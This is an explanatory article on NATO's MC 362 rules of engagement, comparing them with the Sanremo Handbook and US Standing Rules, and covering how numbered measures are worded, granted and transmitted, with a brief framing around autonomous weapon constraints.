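# NATO's Numbered Rules of Engagement as Constraints for Autonomous Systems

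## What are rules of engagement, and what is NATO's MC 362?

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders or guidance from a competent authority that permit or limit the use of force and other provocative military actions. A ship's captain consults them before firing a warning shot, and a pilot before crossing a border. NATO keeps its ROE in MC 362, a document of its Military Committee, the alliance's senior military body. MC 362 sets out NATO's policy on ROE and contains a catalogue of numbered measures that each permit or prohibit a stated action. For each mission, commanders request measures from the catalogue and political authorities grant them. The granted measures, with their details filled in, make up the mission's profile.

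ROE also cover "provocative" acts that involve no shooting, such as pointing a radar at a foreign ship or holding an exercise beside a nervous neighbour, which can start a crisis. They do not assign missions or teach tactics. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), an unofficial public catalogue, leaves both to operation orders and commanders' judgement. It also notes that ROE are binding commands in some countries and only guidance in others. The *NATO Legal Deskbook* (Bumgardner, Cassatella and colleagues, 2010), a reference work by alliance legal staff, describes the same split within NATO, where national law decides what happens to a soldier who breaks a rule.

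### Law, policy and military need

Bumgardner and colleagues write that legal, political and operational considerations shape NATO's ROE. Each narrows what a force may do. Suppose, for example, that an artillery battery has the coordinates of an enemy mortar, but nobody on its side can see the mortar. The law of armed conflict, the international law that governs conduct in war, allows the battery to fire if it has taken the required precautions and does not expect excessive harm to civilians.

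Policy may still forbid the shot. Boddens Hosang, a legal official at the Netherlands Ministry of Defence, uses this case in *Control Through ROE in Military Operations* (2021), written in a personal capacity. A government that wants fewer civilian casualties than the law would tolerate, or that fears bad press, can ban long-range fire unless an observer can see the target. If the mortar is next to a bridge that the commander needs intact for the next day's advance, the commander can also forbid heavy shells anywhere near the bridge. The battery may then fire only with an observer in place and only at a safe distance from the bridge, although the law alone would have allowed more.

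A commander who finds the ROE too restrictive for the threat may request broader ones, and higher authority may approve them. ROE may be stricter than the law of armed conflict, but no request or political decision can allow the force to do what that law forbids.

### Self-defence and the mission

Soldiers may use force to defend themselves or to carry out their mission. A warship enforcing an arms embargo may face both situations. If a speedboat opens fire on the warship, the crew can shoot back in self-defence, normally without a granted measure. If a freighter ignores an order to stop but threatens nobody, a shot into its engine room would only enforce the embargo, so the captain needs a granted measure to fire it.

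Cole and colleagues' Sanremo Handbook applies self-defence at four levels: the individual, the unit, other people outside the force, and the nation. Force in self-defence must be necessary, meaning peaceful alternatives have run out, do not exist or would not suffice. It must also be proportional, so its nature, duration and scope must not exceed what the defence requires. In peacetime, the use of force to accomplish a mission depends instead on the assigned task and on national and international law. In armed conflict, mission force can also be used against enemy fighters who threaten nobody when attacked.

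According to Bumgardner and colleagues, NATO's position is that alliance ROE do not limit the right of self-defence, which individuals and units exercise under their own national law, so soldiers in the same force can have different rights of self-defence. The United States and some other countries accept force in defence of certain designated property, while others hold that deadly force is never lawful merely to save property, however sensitive. Two sentries from different countries guarding the same ammunition depot could be under different rules about using force against a thief.

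Lawyers also disagree on whether a commander may take away the right of self-defence. Canada's manual on the use of force allows commanders to order their units not to respond to an imminent threat. Admiral Woodward, who commanded British forces in the Falklands War, wrote that he had in effect removed part of some commanders' right of self-defence because he did not want the war to start early and in confusion. Other countries would regard such an order as beyond a commander's power. The Sanremo catalogue includes measures that let a country restrict individual or unit self-defence if its law permits.

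Under the Sanremo definitions, either a hostile act (an attack) or hostile intent (the threat of an imminent attack) can trigger the right of self-defence. Cole and colleagues acknowledge that some countries use the same terms in relation to the mission rather than self-defence.

NATO's definitions in MC 362/1, the 2003 edition, are broader. Bumgardner and colleagues report that the document defines a hostile act as any intentional act that seriously harms or endangers NATO-led forces or others NATO has designated. Examples include laying mines that restrict NATO's movement and deliberately impeding a NATO operation. Hostile intent requires both the capability and preparedness to inflict damage and evidence of an intention to do so. The political situation also matters. For example, a military aircraft that crosses into NATO airspace and ignores instructions may be carrying a defector.

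Training scenarios from the NATO School in Oberammergau, described in *The Development of NATO's Rules of Engagement* (Lin, 2014), show the difference between the two usages. All are set in Afghanistan. In one, gunmen fire on a patrol, and the patrol responds in self-defence. In another, a man leads a donkey carrying a home-made bomb towards a road that patrols often use. He is not about to attack anyone, but the school classes his conduct as hostile intent, and the patrol may attack him under a granted measure. Under the Sanremo definition, he shows no hostile intent until an attack is imminent. Anyone who carries the term from one catalogue to the other without checking its definition will misjudge some cases in which people may be killed.

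### MC 362 and its editions

MC 362/1 is dated 30 June 2003. Lin, an officer who taught at Taiwan's National Defense University, also gives 27 June as the day the Military Committee adopted it, and Bumgardner and colleagues say it was promulgated in July. The dates probably mark successive steps in one procedure. Work on the document, which updated an earlier MC 362, ran from 1999 to 2003. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's highest decision-making body, approved it. It combines land, sea and air rules in one catalogue for use in peacetime, crisis and conflict.

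MC 362/1 does not appear to be the only standing multinational ROE system, at least today, although Bumgardner and colleagues call it that. Boddens Hosang lists a European Union policy on the use of force and a set of United Nations model rules alongside it.

A later edition, MC 0362/2, has since replaced MC 362/1. The change appears in the lists of policy documents at the front of NATO's doctrine manuals. For ROE, Edition C of *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (*AJP-3*, 2019) lists MC 362/1, while Edition F of the senior manual, *Allied Joint Doctrine* (*AJP-01*, 2022), lists MC 0362/2. Edition D of *AJP-3*, which replaced Edition C on the British Ministry of Defence's website on 4 September 2025, also lists MC 0362/2.

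The change therefore seems to have happened between February 2019 and December 2022, though it could have been earlier, because a reference list may cite an edition that has already been replaced. The lists don't give the issue date of MC 0362/2 or indicate what it changed. Bumgardner and colleagues and Lin both wrote years before the change, so their descriptions of NATO's measures and their numbers come from a superseded edition, and the details may no longer hold.

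Lin links five NATO operations to MC 362/1:

- the peace support force in Kosovo;
- the International Security Assistance Force in Afghanistan;
- Active Endeavour, a counter-terrorism patrol in the Mediterranean;
- Ocean Shield, against piracy off Somalia;
- Unified Protector, over Libya in 2011.

The first three began before June 2003, so MC 362/1 can have governed only their later years. The other two show the range of operations a single catalogue had to cover. Over Libya the alliance flew more than 26,500 sorties, including more than 9,700 strike sorties, while its ships enforced an arms embargo and boarded some 300 vessels. Off Somalia, small groups of warships spent years watching, stopping and searching suspected pirates. The Libyan air campaign relied heavily on measures about attacking and identifying targets, while those on boarding, diversion and warning shots were more useful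 to the patrols off Somalia.

### What the public can read

NATO does not freely publish MC 362/1 or its successor. Bumgardner and colleagues describe MC 362/1 as unclassified, but an unclassified NATO document is still for official use. They warn that readers outside NATO may not be able to obtain the documents they cite. Unofficial copies are of little help because outsiders have no official text to check them against.

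The public can read descriptions of MC 362. The *NATO Legal Deskbook* contains the definitions of ROE, hostile act and hostile intent, the titles of several series (numbered families of measures on one activity) and a handful of sample measures. The *Deskbook* says it is not an official NATO statement. Lin's article, in Chinese, covers many more of the series and mentions separate guidance for air and maritime operations. Neither supplies the full official text, with its notes and annexes, in NATO's own wording.

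Mission profiles are even harder to see. A catalogue of possible measures reveals little, but the list of measures granted for a particular operation would show an enemy how close he can come before being fired on. NATO therefore classifies its ROE once they enter an operation plan. This also explains why the sources appear to disagree. Bumgardner and colleagues write that secrecy around ROE has eased, while the preface to the Sanremo Handbook reports that almost all its reviewers thought real-world ROE must stay classified. General policy and training material can circulate more widely than a live profile without putting a mission at risk.

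The Sanremo Handbook exists because of this secrecy. Dennis Mandsager of the US Naval War College found that international classes on ROE kept stalling because some students knew little about the subject and others knew classified rules that they could not discuss with their classmates. He recruited Alan Cole of the Royal Navy, Phillip Drew of the Canadian Forces and Rob McLaughlin of the Royal Australian Navy, and the four spent three years drafting a catalogue that any country could use. They tested drafts in workshops and naval courses at the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, Italy, which published the handbook in November 2009.

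The Handbook has no official standing. It does not necessarily represent the views of the Institute or of the drafters' governments, and it binds a force only if that force's authorities adopt the text. Because countries disagree about the law, Cole and colleagues offer several options for each activity, often inconsistent, and leave the choice to whoever drafts the profile.

Its successor, the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*, appeared in *International Law Studies*, a journal of the US Naval War College. It too is a guide for drafting national and multinational ROE, for training, exercises, war games and operations.

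These handbooks are reasonable stand-ins for NATO's catalogue because anyone may read, quote and criticise them, and because the Sanremo catalogue works in a similar way. Both it and MC 362/1 consist of numbered measures with blanks for the drafter to fill, as Boddens Hosang points out. The two catalogues use different numbering, so a measure number is meaningful only if the reader knows which catalogue it comes from. Series 42, for example, covers attack in MC 362/1 but the inspection, seizure and destruction of property in the Sanremo Handbook.

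### Autonomous weapon systems

An autonomous weapon system is one that can select and engage targets without further human action once a person has activated it. The measures in a numbered ROE catalogue could be treated as software constraints because each permits or prohibits a named action, often within a stated area or distance, and a program might check those conditions before the weapon acts. US policy already requires the people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to do so in accordance with the applicable ROE, according to the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*.

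## How is a numbered measure written, and how is the catalogue arranged?

The catalogue that Cole and colleagues drafted for the Sanremo Handbook contains 292 measures. Nearly all of them consist of an action, often a condition, and then the words "is permitted" or "is prohibited". The examples that follow are Sanremo measures, and their numbers are Sanremo's, not NATO's.

### The parts of a measure

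Series 23 regulates warning shots outside self-defence. The Handbook's glossary defines a warning shot as one fired near a person, vessel or aircraft as a signal to stop at once, with no intention of causing damage or injury. Drafters can choose among four measures:

- 23 A prohibits warning shots.
- 23 B permits them "in the vicinity of (SPECIFY elements)".
- 23 C permits them "to compel compliance with (SPECIFY instructions)".
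- 23 D permits them without any condition.

In "23 C", the number stands for the series and the letter for the measure. Suppose a government sends a frigate to enforce an embargo near a disputed island. If the government fears that any gunfire would start a crisis, it can choose 23 A. If it wants the captain to be able to stop a freighter, it can choose 23 C and name the orders the freighter must obey. The captain could fire across the bow of a ship that ignored those orders, but could not fire to scare off a boat full of journalists. Under 23 D, the captain could do both, as far as the law allowed.

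The word SPECIFY marks a slot that the drafter must fill, for example with a range, a weapon type, a nationality or a kind of conduct. Some slots take a single figure, such as the minimum altitude for reconnaissance flights in 52 C. Other measures require much more detail. Measure 131 B, on attacks against computer networks, has four slots: who must authorise the attack, what effect it may have, which systems it may hit and who owns them. Measure 31 B requires visual identification of a target plus some number or combination of twelve other means, among them thermal imaging, flight path and the electronic "friend or foe" signal.

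Drafters have some freedom in what they put in the slots. In the Handbook's sample profile, for a fictional operation enforcing United Nations sanctions, the "instructions" slot of 23 C contains the number of a Security Council resolution. A resolution is addressed to governments, so somebody still has to work out which radio orders to a ship's master would count as enforcing it.

Many measures also set a level of force. Series 21, on freedom of movement, has three steps. Measure 21 A prohibits any force to stop people from obstructing members of the force, 21 B permits non-deadly force, and 21 C permits force "up to and including deadly force". Measures 21 D to 21 F repeat these steps for the obstruction of other people whom the drafter names. Deadly force means force intended or likely to kill, or to cause serious injury resulting in death, whether or not anybody dies. Permission to use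 it includes every lesser degree of force that the law permits, so a drafter who grants 21 C need not add 21 B. Series 23, on warning shots, has no such steps because a warning shot is by definition not intended to hurt anyone.

A measure states who may act or where only if it has a slot for that information. Measure 23 D, for example, does not mention a frigate or a sea. The operation order names the force and sets the area of operations in which the ROE apply.

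Drafters can attach an amplification, marked AMPN, to a measure. The catalogue includes one for 30 A, which permits attacks on declared hostile forces and other military objectives. This amplification lists the hostile forces as the combatants of a named nation, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and any other group or vessel that the drafter adds. In the sample profile, an amplification to 24 B makes disabling fire a retained measure, which is not in effect until the operation's commander releases it.

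Series 23 moves from a prohibition to a broad permission more neatly than most series do. In 45 of the 55 series, measure A is a prohibition. The other ten include series 10, where 10 A permits force in individual self-defence with listed exceptions, and the piracy series, where the only prohibition is 94 E. A count of the catalogue gives 216 permissions, 73 prohibitions and three requirements (31 A to 31 C), which set out how a force must identify a target. Sorting measures by letter alone would therefore misclassify many of them.

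### The Sanremo layout

The catalogue assigns ten series numbers to each group of related activities. The table shows the 14 groups and the 55 series in use. The last column counts the measures written out in each group, excluding the spare letters.

| Group | Subject | Series in use | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19 | Defence of self and others | 10 individual; 11 unit; 12 other people; 13 nation | 21 |
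| 20–29 | Mission accomplishment | 20 force for the mission; 21 free movement; 22 interference with ships and aircraft; 23 warning shots; 24 disabling fire; 25 search and detention; 26 release of captives; 27 indirect fire | 40 |
| 30–39 | Targeting in armed conflict | 30 attack; 31 identification; 32 neutrals | 12 |
| 40–49 | Property | 40 protection in general; 41 vital or named property; 42 inspection, seizure, destruction | 23 |
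| 50–59 | Geographic positioning | 50 borders and areas; 51 ground reconnaissance; 52 air reconnaissance; 53 distance from others; 54 exercises near an adversary; 55 diversions; 56 barriers; 57 zones; 58 navigation | 44 |
| 60–69 | Warnings and harassment | 60 warnings; 61 harassment; 62 shadowing; 63 sensors and illumination | 23 |
| 70–79 | Carrying weapons | 70 authority to carry | 6 |
| 80–89 | Mines, cluster munitions, booby traps | 80 land mines; 81 cluster munitions; 82 booby traps | 16 |
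| 90–99 | Maritime operations | 90 law enforcement; 91 submarines; 92 naval mines; 93 boarding; 94 piracy | 39 |
| 100–109 | Air operations | 100 air to surface; 101 air to sub-surface; 102 air to air | 10 |
| 110–119 | Help to civil authorities | 110 use of force; 111 search and arrest; 112 treatment of detainees | 24 |
| 120–129 | Crowds and riots | 120 force; 121 chemical agents; 122 munitions and water cannon | 10 |
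| 130–139 | Information operations | 130 electronic warfare; 131 computer networks; 132 psychological operations; 133 deception | 15 |
| 140–149 | Outer space | 140 interference with satellites; 141 neutralising or destroying them | 9 |

That leaves 85 spare series numbers inside the groups, as well as the unused letters in each series and all numbers from 150 upwards. Planners use the spares when a mission needs a measure that the catalogue lacks. In a sample message, a commander asks for 50 F, a new measure on entering a country's territorial sea to disrupt smuggling. The existing 50 D would have covered this, because it permits entry into a named area for a named purpose. Two profiles can therefore grant the same permission under different numbers, and 50 F may mean something else in the next operation.

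The same words can also appear under two numbers. Measures 25 A and 111 A both prohibit the search of persons whom the drafter names. According to the purpose line at the head of each series, Series 111 applies to operations related to law enforcement and Series 25 to other operations. A reader therefore needs the number to know which searches the measure covers.

A number without its sentence is no safer, as a slip in the Handbook shows. One of its model documents is a table comparing the ROE of four nations in a coalition. In the row for warning shots, numbered 23A, one nation's entry is "YES". This seems to mean that the nation may fire warning shots, but 23A is the prohibition, so a planner who looked it up would conclude the opposite. Cole and colleagues ask that messages requesting or authorising ROE contain the full text of each measure, and this slip is a good reason to do so.

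### The measures every profile needs

Every Sanremo profile must contain a measure from each of five series: individual self-defence (10), unit self-defence (11), protection of others (12), warnings (60) and the carrying of weapons (70). A mission that goes beyond self-defence also needs a measure from Series 20, which sets how much force the mission justifies. In armed conflict, the profile must also include measures from Series 30, on attack, and Series 32, on neutrals, which brings the minimum to eight measures.

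The compulsory measure may be a prohibition. For example, a government that wants its disaster-relief troops unarmed must ban weapons by choosing 70 A instead of leaving weapons unmentioned. Planners therefore have to answer the basic questions before the troops leave.

For everything else, the Handbook suggests which series to consider. It lists 16 for maritime operations, and the lists for land, sea and air all include warning shots. It also tells drafters to review the rest of the catalogue, since each mission is different.

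The Handbook's own sample profile fails the test because none of its eight measures comes from Series 60 or Series 70. They cover self-defence, protection of others, mission force, warning shots, disabling fire, diversion and boarding. Read literally, the drafting rules leave the boarding party's pistols unauthorised, although any naval officer would assume that a party with permission to use deadly force may carry them.

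### What silence means

The Sanremo Handbook takes what it calls a restrictive approach. If the profile does not address an action, commanders must assume that they have no authority to carry it out. For example, a patrol whose profile has no measure on laser designators may not use a designator, even if the law would allow it.

There are two stated exceptions. Individual and unit self-defence need no grant and remain unlimited unless a measure in the first group specifically limits them. Ships and aircraft also keep their ordinary rights of navigation and overflight, including freedom on the high seas, passage through straits and territorial waters, and "assistance entry", the right to enter foreign waters without permission to rescue people whose position is reasonably well known. A government that wants its ships to stay out of such waters has to say so, for instance with 50 A or 58 A.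 Under a note to Series 27, a force may also use artillery and other indirect fire without a measure as long as an observer can see where the rounds land.

A quarter of the measures in the catalogue are prohibitions, even though actions are generally forbidden unless a measure permits them. Prohibitions on navigation are needed because ships can sail freely until somebody restricts them. Others answer a compulsory series or make an exception to a wider permission. For example, a government could grant 20 C, which permits deadly force to accomplish the mission, and add 23 A to prohibit warning shots. The remaining prohibitions add clarity, because a sailor who reads "prohibited" does not need to know the default.

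The default is less clear when a profile grants a broad permission but omits a related series. For example, a profile might grant 20 C but have no measure from Series 23. Permission for deadly force includes lesser degrees of force, which suggests that the ship may fire warning shots, but the profile doesn't mention them, which suggests that it may not. The sample profile includes both 20 C and 23 C, so its drafters seem to have thought a separate measure necessary, or at least prudent.

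Self-defence raises the opposite problem. Measure 10 B permits non-deadly force in individual self-defence and does not mention deadly force. It withholds deadly force if the general default applies, but changes nothing if the exception for self-defence applies, because it contains no express limit. The first reading is probably the intended one, because otherwise there would be no reason to choose 10 B. A government that wants to limit a soldier's self-defence would do better to state the limit explicitly in 10 A, which has a slot for exceptions.

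### The American catalogue

The United States uses the opposite default. Its Standing Rules of Engagement date from June 2005, and the Department of Defense (2023) released a censored copy after a freedom-of-information request. Under these rules, commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic to accomplish the mission unless an approved measure restricts it or it needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or a combatant commander (the head of one of the large US commands). The stated aim is to give commanders as much flexibility as possible and keep them from hesitating over whether to use force.

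A Sanremo commander therefore looks through the profile for a permission, while an American commander looks for a restriction or a requirement to ask. If the profile doesn't mention an action, the Sanremo commander may not take it, but the American commander may. American troops under a multinational force's control follow that force's ROE for the mission if the Secretary of Defense orders it, so their default can change.

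The United States also sometimes uses the restrictive approach. The document that contains the Standing Rules also contains rules on the use of force for military support to civil authorities at home and for guarding bases. Under those rules, forces need the Secretary's consent to use any weapon or tactic that is not already approved. The default seems to depend on how much freedom a government is willing to give its forces in a given setting, and the United States gives its forces less freedom among its own citizens.

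American "supplemental measures" have three-digit numbers. The first digit shows who may approve the measure, which a Sanremo number does not show. The Secretary of Defense may approve measures 001 to 099, and combatant commanders may approve 100 to 199. Lower commanders may use those from 200 up, with separate blocks for the sea (300s), the air (400s), land (500s) and space (600s, empty in 2005). Spare numbers fill the gaps, as in the Sanremo catalogue. Measure 023, one of the few with legible text, lets combatant commanders approve products for psychological operations and ends with a blank for restrictions.

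It is harder to establish which of these measures authorise and which restrict, because the sources draw the line at different numbers. In the main text of the instruction, measures below 100 cover actions that need the Secretary's approval, and those from 100 to 599 let commanders limit the use of force. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in the 2020 edition of a handbook for US military lawyers, puts the line at 200. According to that chapter, measures reserved to the President, the Secretary or combatant commanders generally permit something otherwise off limits, while measures delegated to subordinate commanders "are all restrictive in nature".

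The sample messages in the released copy support the chapter's placement of the line between limits and permissions. In one of them, a task force requests measure 110 so that it can use riot control agents, including pepper spray, to protect its people and buildings. This is a request for permission, but measure 110 is in the block that the main text treats as limits.

The instruction also allows supplemental measures to authorise an action where somebody wants clarity, so calling them "all restrictive" goes too far. In another sample message, a commander issues measure 288 with the words "warn off intruding Orange forces" (Orange is a fictional country) and measure 249 A with an instruction to keep Orange's combatants under visual surveillance. Both look like orders to do something, which the Sanremo Handbook would leave to the operation order. The censors blacked out the catalogue text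 of both measures, so these words may be the commander's additions to a restrictive text. On the available evidence, measures below 200 mostly authorise and those above it mostly restrict, but the number alone does not show which a particular measure does.

These messages also differ from Sanremo ones in form. They give a measure's number and the detail that fills it in, such as 257 and a distance of 50 nautical miles from two coasts, but omit its wording, which the recipient must look up in the classified catalogue. The Department of Defense treats a measure's number and its meaning as confidential when they appear together, though each is unclassified on its own. Omitting the wording makes the messages short and hard for outsiders to read, but a mistyped digit could turn one order into another, with no text to reveal the error.

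### What is known of NATO's numbers

The Sanremo and American numbers do not help a reader decode a NATO profile. Attack is Series 30 in the Sanremo Handbook but Series 42 in MC 362/1. Without NATO's full wording, an outsider cannot compare a NATO series with Sanremo Series 23 letter by letter.

The *NATO Legal Deskbook* and Lin's article make public only a few NATO measure numbers, all from MC 362/1. Its successor, MC 0362/2, may have kept these numbers, changed some or reused them for other activities, so anyone who quotes a NATO measure by number should name the edition.

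## Who requests a measure, who grants it, and how does it reach the unit?

In a NATO operation, commanders request measures and the North Atlantic Council grants them. Measure 321 in MC 362/1, the 2003 edition, is one of the few whose wording is public. It authorises chemical riot control agents, such as tear gas, for crowd control, subject to restrictions in a separate document. A battalion commander facing an angry crowd may want tear gas within the hour, but the allied governments decide jointly in the Council because footage of NATO troops firing gas at civilians would cause trouble for all of them.

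### The NATO approval chain

A mission gets its first profile while NATO is still planning the operation. Bumgardner and colleagues describe the steps as they stood in 2010, when Allied Command Operations, the alliance's strategic command, was trying out a new planning directive:

1. The Council issues an Initiating Directive, which records its decision on the operation.
2. Subordinate headquarters, led by Allied Command Operations, draft a concept of operations and send it to the Council through the Military Committee.
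3. If the Council approves the concept, the planners write a full operation plan and send it up by the same route.
4. The Council approves the plan and then the ROE.
5. The Council issues an Execution Directive, and the strategic command follows it with an Activation Order.

Operations staff draft the ROE. Lawyers help them keep the text consistent with international law, the mission's political mandate, and the laws and policies of the NATO countries. The ROE go to the Council as a separate document from the plan, presumably so governments can debate a measure such as the use of tear gas without reopening debate on the rest of the operation.

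The Military Committee passes these papers to the Council with its advice, but the main decisions are political. It has a larger role in contingency plans, which cover operations that may never happen, because the Committee itself approves the ROE in those plans. The Council decides by consensus, so a single government can block a measure. The Council gives orders to the forces that member states provide, but its approval doesn't give the operation a legal basis, which has to come from elsewhere, such as a Security Council resolution or the host country's invitation.

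Once the operation is under way, a commander who wants another measure sends a ROE request (ROEREQ) to the next headquarters up. Only the Council can change the ROE, although in 2010 NATO's Defence Planning Committee could too. The request therefore probably follows the same route as the original plan, through Allied Command Operations and the Military Committee.

The reply to a request is either an authorisation (ROEAUTH) or a denial (ROEDENY). An implementation message (ROEIMPL) then puts a granted measure into effect in the operation. NATO also uses ROEAMPS messages, which add amplifications, and ROESUMS messages, which summarise the measures that higher authority has approved or modified.

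Few soldiers will read these messages. Bumgardner and colleagues advise commanders to consider a plain-language version that troops can carry on a pocket card. The most junior soldier has to understand it, but the simpler wording must not change the policy the Council approved. The card supplements the official implementation message. When the ROE change, somebody has to replace the cards and update the training, or a soldier may keep following a measure the Council has cancelled.

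### What the messages contain

The Sanremo Handbook, by Cole and colleagues, provides formats for such messages, covering a request (ROEREQ), an authorisation (ROEAUTH) and an implementation (ROEIMP, which NATO writes as ROEIMPL). Any commander in the operational chain can send a request to introduce, modify or cancel a measure. The request must explain why the commander needs the change and what will happen if higher authority refuses it. The higher headquarters replies with a ROEAUTH, which can grant or deny the request. A commander who is granted a measure uses a ROEIMP to control how subordinates apply it, and can add guidance, impose restrictions or withhold the measure altogether.

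Each message has a sender, addressees, a subject line with a serial number, references and the same five paragraphs. The Handbook's sample messages come from its fictional sanctions operation against a country called Alpha. Warships from neighbouring Bravo are harassing the force, and Bravo is letting smugglers use its territorial sea. The operation's commander requests two measures, both with Sanremo numbers. Measure 20 D permits force, up to deadly force, against anyone using force to interfere with the mission, and 50 F covers entering Bravo's territorial sea.

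| Paragraph | Request | Authorisation | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Background | Describes Bravo's conduct | Announces what is granted and refused | Repeats the result for the task force |
| 2. New measures | 20 D and 50 F | 20 D | 20 D |
| 3. Measures cancelled | None | None | None |
| 4. Measures still in force | Eight, in full | The same eight | The same eight |
| 5. Remarks | Asks for approval | Refuses 50 F while the UN Secretary-General pursues diplomacy | Repeats the refusal |

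Paragraph 4 of the implementation message must list every earlier measure that remains in force, so a ship only has to keep the latest message. The ship's current profile is that list plus the new measures in paragraph 2, which makes nine measures in this case. In a request, paragraph 2 lists measures that nobody has granted yet, so a reader has to know which type of message it is.

Even the sample messages contain errors. The subject line of the implementation message mislabels it a ROEAUTH. In the authorisation message, the background paragraph lists 20 C as authorised, but the list below it grants 20 D. Since 20 C was already in force, an officer who read only the first paragraph would think the request had achieved nothing. The sample request also omits the consequences of a refusal, which Cole and colleagues require. An experienced officer would probably notice these errors and ask about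 them, as the Handbook requires when ROE are unclear.

A headquarters cancels a measure by listing it in paragraph 3. There is no separate paragraph for modifications, so the simplest way to change a measure is to cancel the old text and authorise a new one in the same message. There is also no message for suspending a measure, but a commander can get the same result by withholding it in a new ROEIMP and restoring it later. The format has no field for when a measure starts or expires. If a measure should last only until Friday, somebody has to write that into its wording, an amplification or the remarks.

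NATO's procedure has a separate message for denying a request, while the Sanremo ROEAUTH covers both approvals and denials. NATO can also send amplifications and summaries in separate messages, whereas the Sanremo format puts amplifications beside the measures and repeats the list of existing measures every time. This repetition makes the messages longer but keeps each permission with its conditions. If NATO sends an amplification separately, a unit that misses it could have the permission without the condition.

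The two procedures also differ in who grants the measures. NATO starts with one collective grant from the Council. The Sanremo procedure has to work for any country or coalition, so the grant may come from national authorities or from the governing body of an international organisation. Cole and colleagues expect higher authority in each country to approve the ROE for its own troops in a multinational force.

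### Retained measures and the limits of a grant

Under the Sanremo procedure, a retained measure such as 24 B, on disabling fire, has no effect until the commander named in its amplification releases it. The commander can release it for a single case, or for a stated period, area or mission. Subordinates request its release by the quickest appropriate means, and formal confirmation follows.

In the Handbook's sample profile, the commander of the operation retains 24 B, and the commander of the multinational force, one level higher, retains 93 G, which covers boarding a suspect ship that does not comply. A frigate captain who wants to stop a smuggler therefore needs the first commander's permission to fire at its engine and the second's to board it. If the second permission is delayed, the captain may disable the ship before the crew is allowed to board it.

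MC 362/1 has a related category, which Bumgardner and colleagues call "dormant ROE", for measures that the Council has approved but that take effect only when a particular contingency occurs. A Sanremo retained measure instead takes effect when a person approves it. The two will often amount to the same thing in practice, because somebody has to decide whether the contingency has occurred. A clear trigger, such as the start of an evacuation, leaves less to decide than "a serious deterioration in security".

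Both systems let commanders narrow a grant but never exceed it. In NATO, authorised commanders can generally withhold from their subordinates a measure the Council has granted, or restrict it further, and the ROE annex should explain when and how. A unit may use only what every level above it has allowed. Suppose the Council grants 321 for a whole country, the force commander limits it to two towns, and a battalion commander in one of them decides that only an officer may order the gas. The battalion commander cannot use the gas in a third town, even though the Council's grant covers it, because the force commander's limit still applies.

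A granted measure allows commanders to use force in the stated circumstances but does not order them to, and the ROE can include "Political Policy Indicators" to help them decide. Special operations forces have the same ROE as conventional troops, though a profile can set different approval procedures and levels of authority for them.

A country can attach a caveat to a measure the Council has granted, for instance by refusing to let its own troops use tear gas. MC 362/1 asks countries to declare such differences so that the force commander can plan around them.

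### A fictional request

Suppose a NATO-led peace support force is guarding a food depot and its commander wants measure 321. The number comes from MC 362/1, and the steps follow the NATO chain as far as public sources describe it. The events and times are invented, and a real request could be much slower or faster.

| Time | Who acts | What happens | State of 321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 08:00 | Battalion at the depot | Faces a hostile crowd with no measure on tear gas in its profile | Absent |
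| Day 1, 20:00 | Force commander | Sends a ROEREQ for 321 | Requested |
| Day 2, 14:00 | Allied Command Operations | Supports the request and forwards it | Requested |
| Day 4, 11:00 | Military Committee | Advises the Council to agree if the force commander retains the measure | Requested |
| Day 6, 16:00 | North Atlantic Council | Agrees by consensus, and a ROEAUTH goes out | Granted |
| Day 6, 21:00 | Allied Command Operations | Sends a ROEIMPL with an amplification that retains the measure | Dormant |
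| Day 9, 10:20 | Force commander | Releases it by radio to the depot battalion until 18:00, then confirms in writing | Active for that battalion, dormant for the others |
| Day 9, 18:00 | Depot battalion | Loses the use of the gas when the release expires | Dormant |
| Day 20, 09:00 | North Atlantic Council | Cancels 321 after a local truce, and new messages go down the chain | Withdrawn |

If the Council had refused on Day 6, a ROEDENY would have gone back to the force commander, and 321 would have been absent again. The commander could have sent another request with better reasons. Throughout, the soldiers at the depot keep their right of self-defence, which does not depend on 321.

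For five hours on Day 6, the Council has granted the measure but no unit can use it. A battalion commander who hears about the decision informally still has to wait for the implementation message and then for the force commander's release. Until then, the troops have less permission than the Council intended.

A late cancellation can leave units with too much authority. On Day 20, the battalion's latest message still lists measure 321 because no new one has arrived. The risk is small because the measure is dormant and the force commander can refuse to release it. If a battalion were using the gas that morning, the force commander could stop it immediately by radio, since withholding a measure does not require the Council's approval. Because commanders can narrow a grant themselves, they can restrict force quickly, but any extension beyond the Council's grant has to go back to the governments.

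The example also shows that a measure can be in different states for different units. At 11:00 on Day 9, measure 321 is active at the depot and dormant everywhere else. A headquarters that recorded only the Council's decision would know the most that any battalion could be allowed to do, but not what each battalion may do at that hour.

### ROE in NATO's data formats

NATO already has formats that let computers exchange orders and reports. APP-11 is its catalogue of text messages with standard layouts, and ADatP-3 sets the rules for building them. According to Systematic's *APP-11 & ADatP-3*, a software vendor's guide, the catalogue has more than 400 messages covering every aspect of NATO operations, and systems can exchange them in XML, a format that labels each piece of data. Bumgardner and colleagues call formatted messages useful for ROE requests, so APP-11 may well include one for them,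 but this is an inference.

The Joint Consultation, Command and Control Information Exchange Data Model (JC3IEDM) provides firmer evidence. A data model defines the kinds of record that different countries' systems share, such as a unit, a location or a plan, and how those records relate to one another. NATO ratified JC3IEDM as a standardisation agreement, STANAG 5525. Slides by Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, include a diagram of the model in which RULE-OF-ENGAGEMENT is its own entity, or type of record, alongside capabilities, locations and candidate targets. A command system that follows the standard can therefore store a rule of engagement separately from the order it belongs to.

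The diagram shows the types of record but not the fields inside them. A distance in a SPECIFY slot might have its own field or be part of a sentence that a person has to read. The diagram also has entities for the header and text content of plans and orders, which suggests that a headquarters could send an entire ROE annex as prose. A computer may therefore not be able to interpret the ROE, even though the model includes them.

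The Sanremo messages combine a fixed structure with prose. The sender, addressees, serial number and references have set places, numbered paragraphs separate new measures from cancelled ones, and each measure has its own number. The justification, the wording of each measure, the details in its slots and any amplification are prose. A program that searched the sample authorisation for measures containing "is permitted" would find 50 F in the remarks and might treat it as granted, despite the words to the contrary after it.

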